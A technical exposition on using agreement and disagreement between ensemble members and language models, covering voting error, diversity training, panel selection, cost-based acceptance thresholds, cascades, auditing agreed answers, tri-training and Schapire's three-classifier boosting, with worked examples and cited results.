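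Disagreement between modules can help or hurt a vote. Suppose three modules split two to one. If the two are right, the modules' average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting reduces the error by 1/3. If the two are wrong, the average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting increases the error by 1/3. The modules disagree equally in both cases, so we can't tell whether voting helped without knowing the correct answer. This is why Kuncheva and colleagues could construct both a pattern of success and a pattern of failure for modules of the same accuracy.

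Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, noted that researchers had no agreed definition of diversity for modules that output class labels. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, later proved exact decompositions for several measures of error, including one for predicted probabilities. They found that the effect of diversity depends on the correct labels when error is measured by counting right and wrong answers, which is the measure that matters in a vote. They concluded that designers should balance diversity against the errors of individual members rather than maximise it.

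### Rewarding networks for differing

Networks that train separately each reduce their own error, whatever the others do. Negative correlation learning trains them together and rewards each one for moving away from the group's average. It dates from the late 1990s, and *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) is one of its early descriptions. Each training step lowers network i's output in proportion to

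(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

or raises the output if this quantity is negative. The designer chooses λ, usually between 0 and 1. At 0, each network simply moves towards the true value t. In the distance example, the network that outputs 19 moves up towards 20. With λ = 0.5, the quantity for that network becomes −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so its output moves down, further from the truth. This helps the ensemble because the average of 22 is too high. At λ = 1, the quantity is f̄ − t for every network, so all three move down by the same amount and the ensemble trains as if it were one large network.

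Brown and colleagues explained the effect by averaging the error over possible training sets. For M equally weighted networks:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

The bias is the networks' average systematic error, the variance measures how much a network's output changes with its training, and the covariance measures how far those changes coincide between networks. Adding networks shrinks the variance term but does not remove the covariance, much as adding modules to a vote does not remove the errors they share. Raising λ places more weight on reducing the covariance. Brown and colleagues found that the method clearly outperformed separate training on several tasks with numerical outputs.

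Joint training has worked less well with deep networks. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) reports that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than separately trained ones, because joint training can increase the measured disagreement without making the networks' errors more diverse. For example, if one network adds 5 to all its outputs and another subtracts 5, their disagreement rises even though their average stays the same and neither has learned anything the other has not.

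### When disagreement costs too much accuracy

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers to find out when rewarding disagreement helps. They added one of four reward terms to the training and varied its strength. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate after ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one.

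Large networks are already right and confident on most inputs. If three networks all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, they can differ noticeably only if at least one of them lowers it. A reward for disagreement cannot target only the wrong predictions, because that would require knowing which ones are wrong. The researchers found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most. Small networks have more wrong or uncertain predictions to improve, so the reward harms them less.

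Mixing architectures avoids this drawback if the networks are equally good. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks and found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones whose members performed just as well. But using stronger networks helped much more, even though the strongest gave very similar predictions.

These experiments measured the quality of an averaged answer to every input. A system with an arbiter can sometimes make fewer errors with less accurate modules if those modules share fewer errors. Suppose two modules are each wrong on 5% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 2%. If they never give different wrong answers, they disagree on 6% of inputs. Now suppose that training them to differ raises each error rate to 6% but cuts the shared errors to 1%. The modules then disagree on 10% of inputs. If the arbiter settles a fraction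 a of disputes correctly, the final error rate changes from 2% + 6%(1 − a) to 1% + 10%(1 − a). The change is worthwhile only if the arbiter is right on more than 75% of disputed inputs.

### Choosing a panel from existing models

Few organisations can train several large language models, but many can choose among existing ones. The difficulty is to predict which models will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou tried to do this without any test questions, using 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They compared responses with a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is:

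(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two responses that each compress to 1,000 bytes have a distance of 0.2 if they compress together to 1,200 bytes, and 0.9 if they compress together to 1,900. The researchers also shuffled the characters of every response and removed the part of the distance that could be predicted from the shuffled versions, so that response length and common characters would not determine the result. On all ten benchmarks, models further apart on this measure tended to give the same wrong answer less often, though the link was modest.

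They then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and compared the top 200 with other groups of similar accuracy. A group answered a question only if at least three of its members agreed. The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over the ten benchmarks and separately for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparable groups |
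|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks: right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| All ten benchmarks: wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| All ten benchmarks: no majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: right | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: wrong | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: no majority | 46.1 | 40.6 |

The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on every benchmark and more right answers on nine. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 1.2 fewer right answers and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Most majorities on this exam are wrong, so diversity prevented more wrong majorities than right ones. This helps if the system can pass unanswered questions to an arbiter, but not if only right answers count.

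Even in the diverse groups, voting was less accurate than the best single member. The researchers used half of the questions to pick each group's most accurate member and tested it on the other half, where it answered 84.7% correctly. A majority vote was correct on 72.4%, and a plurality vote, which leaves only ties unanswered, was correct on 78.1%.

A designer who has questions with known answers can directly measure how much each model would add to a panel. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. A less accurate model is therefore worth including only because of how its errors relate to those of the others. To choose a panel, Turkmen and colleagues start with the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer, then repeatedly add the model that gives the most information beyond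 what the chosen models already provide. This additional information is the conditional mutual information I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), the average reduction in uncertainty about the right answer Y from seeing model j's answer Xⱼ when the chosen models' answers X_S are already known.

On medical questions converted to true-or-false form, a panel of five models chosen by this method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. Four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, and their errors were strongly correlated. In one run, the new method chose two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families. A simpler rule that penalised any similarity between answers chose weak models early, including one with an accuracy of 66%, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9% in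 one run, so the best panel of five gained only about half a percentage point.

For each pattern of answers, these panels chose the verdict that had usually been correct in the past, instead of taking a majority vote. This uses known relations between the models' errors, but the number of patterns doubles with every added model. On general-knowledge questions, the error rate was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all 13. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 questions to learn the usual correct verdict for each.

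## When should agreement be accepted without a further check?

A system that compares modules' answers needs a rule for which agreed answers to use at once and which to send to an arbiter, such as a larger model or a person. Checking every answer loses the work that agreement could save, but without any checks the system accepts every error the modules share. The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much work a check takes.

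### A threshold from two costs

Suppose an agreed answer is wrong with probability e, a wrong answer costs W, and a check that always finds the right answer costs K. Accepting the answer costs eW on average and checking it costs K, so accepting is cheaper if

e < K/W

If a check costs £5 and corrects every error, and a wrong answer costs £100, the system should accept answers with an error rate below 5%. Real checks make mistakes too. If a check reduces the error rate from e to c, it prevents an average loss of (e − c)W, where W is the cost of a wrong answer. Accepting the answer unchecked is cheaper whenever this is less than K, the cost of the check. If an arbiter makes the same mistakes as the modules, c stays close to e, so paying for it achieves little even when e is high.

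Figures from Saldivar and Slivinski's *Theoria* (2026) show how to use this threshold. A language model with web search answered 185 expert-level questions, and three methods then decided whether to accept each answer. One method, Theoria, rewrites a solution as small steps, each with a stated justification, and has language models check every step. Each of the other two methods asked one model, Claude Opus or OpenAI's Codex, to score its confidence in each answer as a whole, then accepted the 105 highest-scoring answers, the same number as Theoria. The table groups the answers by how many methods accepted them. The last two columns give the results of accepting each group together with all the groups above it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.

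| Methods accepting | Answers | Wrong | Error rate in group | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 67 | 2 | 3% | 36.2% | 97.0% |
| Exactly two | 42 | 5 | 12% | 58.9% | 93.6% |
| Exactly one | 31 | 8 | 26% | 75.7% | 89.3% |
| None | 45 | 15 | 33% | 100% | 83.8% |

Some of the published counts differ by one between tables, so the group rates are approximate. The next table gives the total loss for each rule over the 185 questions, assuming that a check adds 1 to the loss and always finds the right answer. The rule with the lowest loss in each column is in bold.

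| Rule | Wrong answer costs 2 | Costs 6 | Costs 20 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | **60** | 180 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Accept if any method does | 75 | 135 | 345 | 1,545 |
| Accept if at least two do | 90 | **118** | 216 | 776 |
| Accept if all three do | 122 | 130 | **158** | 318 |
| Check every answer | 185 | 185 | 185 | **185** |

Designers have to apply the error threshold to each group of answers separately, because relying on average precision could lead them to choose the wrong rule. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 6 and a check carries a loss of 1, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The answers that at least one method accepts have an average error rate of 10.7%, which is below the threshold. However, the 31 answers that only one method accepts are wrong 26% of the time, and checking them lowers the total loss from 135 to 118.

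The 3% error rate comes from only 67 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence). It could also be lower than 3%, because some answers counted as wrong may be right. Four AI judges reviewed the nine answers that Theoria had accepted but the answer key marked wrong, and they clearly sided with the key on one and with Theoria on two. The three methods all judged the same solution instead of solving the problem separately, so all three could accept a plausible misreading by the first model.

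### Unanimity, majority and plurality

A similar choice arises when each member of a panel solves the problem. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, put the same questions to four language models from different developers and compared their final answers. The table sorts the answers to two sets of mathematics problems by the number of votes for the leading answer. Its counts were converted from the published percentages.

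| Votes for the leading answer | MATH-500: answers | Wrong | Olympiad problems: answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 425 | 2 (0.5%) | 360 | 27 (8%) |
| Three | 46 | 5 (11%) | 124 | 27 (22%) |
| Two or fewer | 29 | 15 (52%) | 190 | 125 (66%) |

A unanimity rule accepts only the answers in the first row, a majority rule adds the second row, and a plurality rule adds the third, where the leading answer is wrong more often than right. If one wrong answer is as bad as 20 checks, the system should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. It should then accept unanimous answers to the MATH-500 problems but check even unanimous answers to the olympiad problems. A level of agreement that is sufficient for one set of questions can therefore be too low for a harder set in the same subject.

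The four models all agreed on only 26 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the automatic grader marked six of those answers wrong. Liu read all six and found that two were right but in a different form. The other four came from conventions or assumptions that the models shared. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

### Abstaining without a consensus

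A system can also vote among n repeated answers from one model and abstain unless at least k of them match. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, where they call precision "trust" and coverage "yield". Raising k can only reduce the number of correct answers, so the method is useful only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth losing some right ones.

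They describe each question by two numbers. Bewilderment, η, is the chance that the model gives a scattered wrong answer, one that it seldom repeats. Deceptiveness, δ, is the chance that it gives one particular tempting wrong answer when it isn't bewildered. A single response is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ). If the system requires all n responses to match, and scattered answers never form a consensus, then:

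precision = (1 − δ)ⁿ / ((1 − δ)ⁿ + δⁿ)

The factor (1 − η)ⁿ cancels out, so bewilderment lowers coverage but not precision. With δ = 0.2 and five responses, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. With η = 0.3, the system answers such a question only 5.5% of the time. With δ = 0.6, a unanimous answer is right only 12% of the time, although a single response that isn't bewildered is right 40% of the time. A strict threshold therefore makes the answers to deceptive questions less reliable.

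Strict thresholds generally improved precision in experiments with two Llama 3 models. With 50 responses per question from a model that had to answer without showing its work, precision on multiplication problems rose from 61% to 88% as the threshold increased. On problems with several operations, it rose only from 48% to 65%. When a smaller model extracted three findings from 500 heart-surgery reports, precision rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve, and 70% to 93% for leakage through it.

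### Calling a stronger model only on disagreement

A cascade runs cheap models first and calls a more expensive one only when they disagree. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, calculated when this saves money. Suppose k small models each cost a fraction γ of the large model's price, and the cascade passes a share d of the inputs to the large model. The average cost per input, as a multiple of the large model's cost, is

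k^(1−ρ) × γ + d

where ρ describes how far running the small models in parallel reduces their combined cost. It is 0 if the cost of each model adds up in full and 1 if all k cost no more than one. Parallel running can shorten the wait, but a customer who pays for every call still pays for all k models.

In September 2024, one provider charged about $0.20 per million tokens for small models and $5 for a very large Llama model, a price ratio γ of 1/25. Running three small models, each billed separately, therefore costs 12% as much as running the large one. If they disagree on 30% of inputs and the large model handles those, the cascade costs 42% as much as using the large model every time. It saves money as long as they disagree on fewer than 88% of inputs. If each small model instead costs a fifth as much as the large one, the cascade costs 90% as much at the same 30% disagreement rate. In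 the worst case, k small models each cost as much as the large one and never agree, so the cascade costs k + 1 times as much as the large model alone.

If the small models agree on a wrong answer for at most a share ε of all inputs, the cascade's error rate exceeds the large model's by at most ε, because the cascade can be wrong only when it accepts a wrong agreed answer or when the large model errs on an input it receives. An engineer needs labelled inputs to measure ε, since it can't be calculated from the agreement rate. Kolawole and colleagues chose the agreement threshold on a small set of held-out data. Their cascades were often one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single model, and cost 2 to 25 times less than earlier language-model cascades.

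Liu tested a cascade that starts with two models and calls two more if they disagree. On MATH-500, the first two disagreed on 11% of problems, so the cascade needed 2 + 2 × 0.11 = 2.22 calls per problem instead of four. It was right on 95.6% of problems, the same as the full panel. On a set of 30 competition problems, the first two disagreed on 60%, so the cascade needed 3.2 calls per problem. The accuracy was almost bound to match the full panel's, because once two of four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie. The cascade saves calls, but sending disputed problems to a stronger model or a person instead could correct more of the answers.

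Answers in ordinary prose seldom match word for word, so *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) proposes comparing their meanings. Because different code can do the same thing, Liu counted programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on a set of test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, 95.2% passed further tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how improbable the words are under the second model, which removes the need to generate a second answer.

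A cascade can also defer without comparing answers. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, trained additional networks to predict whether each road-sign classifier would be right. The system answered 64.1% of test images correctly and 7.9% wrongly, and rejected the other 28.0%. The first classifier alone was right on 62.5% and wrong on 37.5%. When the researchers made the system answer every image, it was right on 67.3%, so only about one in nine of the rejected images would have been answered correctly. This method needs labelled examples to train the additional networks, while checking agreement needs labels only to set and test the threshold.

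### Estimating error from disagreement

Labels are often scarce once a system is in use, but its disagreement rate is always available. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks from the same training procedure often have a disagreement rate close to the error rate of a single network. If each has an error rate ε, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

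| What differs between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks disagree equals, on average, the error rate of a single network if the collection of networks that the training procedure could produce is calibrated. For example, consider all the images on which 80% of these networks choose class A and 20% choose class B. Calibration means that A is right on 80% of these images and B on 20%. Two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single random network chooses B when A is right, or A when B is right, also with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

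Now suppose A is right on only 60% of these images. The networks still disagree 32% of the time, but each is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%. If every network makes the same wrong choice, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 100%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and an engineer who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that one can probably assume calibration when new inputs resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal found that even for such inputs, calibration worsens as disagreement grows, so the assumption is least reliable for the inputs that matter most. When they tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a collection that also included images from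 another source, calibration was markedly worse.

Disagreement between networks can stay close to their error rate even when the inputs differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, this held except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. An engineer without labels could not have predicted these exceptions.

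*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, among many neural networks, agreement on shifted inputs is linearly related to agreement on familiar inputs, and that this line is close to the one relating accuracy on the two kinds of input. Unlabelled data can therefore be used to predict accuracy after a shift. For some other families of model, the two lines do not match.

Methods that look only at outputs cannot detect a change in which answers are right. If a clinic changes its definition of a disease, the modules still give the same answers for the same scans, but some of those answers become wrong. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) makes this point about disagreement in general. Guarantees about error after a shift therefore need assumptions. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) assumes, roughly, that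 the true labels differ from the classifier's answers no more damagingly than a simple alternative classifier could. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), confidence scores based on agreement stayed more accurate than a model's own word probabilities when the language of the questions changed, but the method's formal guarantee no longer applied.

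A rising disagreement rate is a good reason to collect new labels. A stable one doesn't show that the error rate is stable.

### Auditing agreed answers

Reviewing only disputed inputs misses every error on which the networks agree. Engineers naturally review disputes, because the system has already flagged them and at least one answer in each is wrong. In Doran and Reif's digit experiment, correcting all 73 disputes between the two fully connected networks would have revealed none of their 112 shared errors. Reviewing only disputes can also make a worsening system look better. If retraining makes the modules more alike, they disagree less often and reviewers find fewer errors, even if the number of shared errors has grown.

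The remedy is to check a random sample of agreed answers as well. If their true error rate is b, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − b)ⁿ. For a clean sample to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below b, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3/b

The table gives the required sample sizes, including those for when the auditor finds one or two errors. The engineer should fix the sample size in advance, since extending a sample until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

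| Errors in the sample | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| One | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| Two | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

In the digit experiment, a sample of 299 of the 9,927 images on which the two networks agreed would probably have exposed the problem. It would have contained more than three shared errors on average, with only about a 3% chance of containing none.

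The system should accept agreed answers without a further check if their error rate is below K/W, where K is the cost of a check and W is the cost of a wrong answer. Showing this with a sample that contains no errors takes about 3W/K checks. The total cost is therefore about 3W, or the cost of three wrong answers, whatever the values of K and W. This is small for a system that handles thousands of cases a day, but a system that handles a few dozen a year may do better to check them all.

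A single random sample of all agreed answers can miss a rare kind of answer that is often wrong. In the earlier example, two modules screened 10,000 people and agreed on 8,020 negatives and 180 positives, and more than half of those positives were wrong. A random sample of 299 agreed answers would contain only six or seven positives, so the auditor should sample positives and negatives separately. The audit also needs a source of answers that is not prone to the same mistakes as the modules, such as a laboratory test or a later diagnosis. The engineer has to repeat the audit when the inputs or the modules change.

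### Training on agreed answers

Agreement can also provide labels for training. In tri-training, which Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ming Li introduced in 2005, three classifiers first learn from different random samples of a small labelled set. If two of them then agree on an input from a larger unlabelled set, their answer becomes a training label for the third. The process repeats with each classifier as the learner in turn, and the final system takes a majority vote.

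Some of these labels are wrong, so Zhou and Li limited how many a classifier may receive. They estimated the teachers' error rate from the labelled examples on which the two agree. From one round to the next, the number of new labels must grow while the expected number of wrong ones falls. If the first round adds 1,000 labels with an error rate of 10%, about 100 are wrong, so a second round of 1,500 labels is allowed only if its error rate is below 6.7%. But the estimate can be too low because the classifiers were trained on the same labelled examples. An error that both teachers share also passes directly to the third classifier.

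In test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method from Zuo and colleagues, a single language model answers each unlabelled question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every response that matches it. Zuo and colleagues reported that a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters roughly tripled its score on problems from a 2024 competition without being given any correct answers.

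Liu compared labels taken from the majority answer of one model with labels from three other models. Two Qwen models produced solutions to 6,000 school mathematics problems and trained on the solutions whose final answer matched the label. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on MATH-500.

| Source of the labels | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
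|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Agreement among three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| Answer key | +5.5 | +10.5 |

The other models' answers helped the smaller model much more than its own did, as one would expect if a weak model often repeats its mistakes. The larger model's own answers helped it about as much as the other models' answers did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

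Training a model on its own majority answers rewards consistency, whether or not the answers are right. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, that answer becomes the label, and training makes it more frequent until the right one disappears. A model can even earn the full reward by answering "1" to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first but fell sharply with prolonged training, as the model learned to give the same answer regardless of the question.

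The modules of such a model always agree, so their agreement rate cannot reveal the collapse. Milder training on agreed answers also makes modules more alike, so an acceptance threshold chosen before training may let through more errors than the designer intended. The designer therefore has to set the threshold again after training, using labelled inputs that were held out of it.

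## How is a third module trained to settle disagreements?

An arbiter affects only the inputs on which the first modules disagree, so its value depends on how many disputes arise and how many it settles correctly. If a is the arbiter's accuracy on disputed inputs, then

system accuracy = P(first modules agree and are right) + P(first modules disagree) × a

Two independent modules of accuracy 0.9, choosing between two answers, are both right on 81% of inputs and disagree on 18%. If an arbiter settles a fraction *a* of the disagreements correctly, the system's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18*a*. This is 97.2% when the arbiter settles 90% of them correctly, but only 90%, the same as a single module, when it settles half correctly. Even a perfect arbiter can't raise accuracy above 99%, because both modules are wrong on the other 1% of inputs.

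A module's accuracy on all inputs is usually higher than its accuracy on disputes, because hard inputs are more likely to cause disputes. Suppose that 10% of images are blurred, and that each module is right on 60% of the blurred images and 93.3% of the clear ones, which gives 90% overall. If the modules' errors are independent within each group, blurred images make up 30% of the disputes between two modules. A third module of the same kind then settles only 83% of disputes correctly.

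An arbiter also has to beat the simpler rule of always following the more accurate of the first two modules. In Doran and Reif's digit experiment, the convolutional network was right on 135 of the 158 disputed images, so an arbiter that settled fewer than 85% of them correctly would make the system less accurate than that network alone.

### A third module of the same kind

With two possible answers, a third module must agree with one of the first two, so calling it only for disputes gives the same result as a majority vote of all three. With more possible answers, it may agree with neither. If two sign classifiers output 20 and 70 and the third outputs 50, a majority vote produces no answer, while a system that always follows its arbiter accepts 50. The designer can instead restrict the arbiter to whichever of 20 and 70 it gives the higher probability. The arbiter then can't correct the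 result when both first answers are wrong, but both were wrong for only 6 of the 158 disputed digits.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a third module decides the result. Three language models judged whether chatbots' answers to questions about business documents stated particular facts they should contain, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then left out each judge in turn and counted how often the other two disagreed.

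| Judge left out | Other two disagree |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.0% |

Calling Gemini only when Claude and GPT-5.4 disagree would produce the same verdicts with 2.11 calls per fact instead of three.

The pairwise disagreement rates add up to 47.1%. Each two-to-one split counts as a disagreement in two of the three pairs, so the judges split on half of that, or about 24% of facts. The rates also imply that Gemini was outvoted on about 12% of facts, Claude on about 10% and GPT-5.4 on less than 2%, so the panel reached the same verdict as GPT-5.4 alone about 98% of the time. This is probably because the judges differed in strictness. Claude accepted 63.5% of the facts, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%, and when judges differ mainly in strictness, the majority verdict usually matches that of the middle judge.

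Shaik and colleagues kept all three judges because each casts the deciding vote on a substantial share of facts. But how often a judge casts the deciding vote doesn't show whether those votes were right. If GPT-5.4 settles the 22% of facts on which the other two disagree, a ten-point change in its accuracy on those facts changes the panel's accuracy by 2.2 points.

### Schapire's three classifiers

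Choosing the third module's training examples carefully can give a guarantee that an ordinary vote lacks. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) showed that an algorithm that can always learn to classify slightly better than guessing can be used to build a classifier with as few errors as one likes, which answered a question raised by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. A majority vote among classifiers trained in the same way may not achieve this, because they may all make the same mistakes. Schapire's method therefore changes the examples from which the second and third classifiers learn. It assumes that there are only two possible answers and that the training labels are correct.

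1. The first classifier learns from ordinary examples.
2. For each of the second classifier's examples, toss a coin. On heads, draw ordinary examples until the first classifier gets one right. On tails, draw until it gets one wrong. The first classifier is right on only half of the resulting set, so the second must learn something new to do better than guessing.
3. The third classifier learns from ordinary examples on which the first two disagree.

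In use, the system accepts the first two classifiers' answer if they agree and the third's answer if they don't. Schapire proved that if each classifier has an error rate of at most ε on new examples of the kind it learned from, the combined system's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most 3ε² − 2ε³.

To see why, suppose each error rate is exactly 10%. Out of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the first classifier gets 100 wrong and 900 right. The second classifier's training set gave these two groups equal weight, so its error rates on them average 10% and add up to 20%. The table shows three ways that 20% could be split between the groups.

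| Inputs out of 1,000 | Second errs on 0% and 20% | On 10% and 10% | On 20% and 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the first wrong | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Only the second wrong | 0.2 × 900 = 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Disputed | 280 | 180 | 80 |
| Disputes the third gets wrong | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| **Errors of the system** | **28** | **28** | **28** |

The first percentage in each heading is the second classifier's error rate on the 100 inputs that the first got wrong, and the other is its error rate on the remaining 900. The total is always 28 because each increase of ten shared errors comes with 100 fewer disputes, and the third classifier would have got ten of those disputes wrong.

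The same cancellation works for any ε. Let s be the second classifier's error rate where the first is wrong. Its error rate where the first is right must then be 2ε − s, and the system's error rate is

εs + ε[ε(1 − s) + (1 − ε)(2ε − s)] = 3ε² − 2ε³

The first term counts the shared errors, and the second is the third classifier's error rate multiplied by the share of disputed inputs. The overlap s drops out, so the proof does not assume that the classifiers err independently. Schapire also showed that the limit holds when some of the error rates are below ε.

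In the last column of the table, the second classifier alone makes 20 errors, fewer than the combined system. Schapire's full procedure therefore measures the error rates of the first two classifiers and stops if either is accurate enough.

An ordinary majority vote among independent modules of the same accuracy also has an error rate of 2.8%, but if the modules are not independent, the vote can be wrong on up to 15% of inputs. Schapire's method can also combine three trios, treating each as one classifier, which lowers the limit from 2.8% to about 0.23%.

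### When the third classifier cannot learn enough

The proof assumes that the algorithm can reach error rate ε on all three kinds of example, instead of assuming independence. Wrong labels and unreadable inputs can make that error rate impossible to reach.

Suppose that the first classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and that 2% of the labels are wrong at random. The classifier then appears to be wrong on 6.8% of examples, but 28% of these apparent mistakes are correct answers with wrong labels. Training a second classifier to correct the first one's mistakes would therefore also teach it the wrong answers for these mislabelled examples. Disputes between classifiers can be found without labels, so random labelling mistakes are no more common among them than elsewhere. In practice, however, people are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images and classifiers are more likely to disagree about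 them, so labelling mistakes are more common among disputes.

The third module cannot learn to settle some disputes. Suppose that 2% of images are so damaged that any module can only guess between two answers. Two independent guesses differ half of the time, so these images cause disputes on 1% of all inputs. If the first two modules disagree on 5% of inputs, a fifth of the disputes are about damaged images, and the third module can settle at most 90% of disputes correctly. If better training reduces disagreement to 2% of inputs, half of the disputes are about damaged images, and the limit falls to 75%. Improving the first two modules can therefore make the remaining disputes harder to settle.

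### Boosted digit networks

Schapire's method was an early form of boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and focuses each new one on examples that were difficult for the earlier ones. *Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm* (Drucker, Schapire and Simard, 1993) applied the method to neural networks that read handwritten digits from US postal codes.

Their main practical problem was finding enough examples. If the first network is wrong on 5% of images, it takes about 30,000 new images to find 1,500 that it gets wrong. They had only 9,709 training images, so they made more by slightly shifting, rotating, stretching or thickening the digits. They passed 153,000 altered images through the first network to collect 9,709 for training the second, and 195,000 through both networks to collect 9,709 images on which the two disagreed for training the third.

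The next table gives the results on 2,007 other images. The last column shows the share of images the system must leave unanswered to reduce the error rate on the rest to 1%.

| System | Error rate | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Second network | 5.8% | |
| Third network | 16.9% | |
| Third network settles disputes | 4.0% | |
| Outputs of the first two added | 3.9% | 7.9% |
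| Outputs of all three added | 3.6% | 6.6% |

An arbiter trained only on disputes can be useful even if it would perform poorly in place of either of the first two modules. The third network made more than three times as many errors as the first when it classified every image, but using it as an arbiter reduced the number of images the system misclassified by about 18.

But adding the outputs of the first two networks, without a third, worked about as well. The third network helped more when its outputs were added to the others' (soft voting) than when it acted as an arbiter. On a larger collection of digits, adding the outputs of two networks reduced the error rate from 1.4% to 0.8%, and Drucker and colleagues decided not to train a third.

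If each network had been wrong on only 4.9% of the examples it was trained to handle, Schapire's formula would have guaranteed an error rate of 0.7%. The later training sets were harder, so the guarantee did not apply. About 2% of the test images were also badly cut from the postal codes, with some fives missing their tops, and altered copies of the same 9,709 images are not the independent examples that the proof requires. In a follow-up, *Boosting and Other Ensemble Methods* (1994), Drucker and other researchers found that a single network was best when training data was scarce and boosting was best when it was plentiful.

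Today a designer can often collect disputes with less labelling by running the first two modules on unlabelled inputs and having people label only the inputs on which the modules disagree.

### Arbiters trained on disputes

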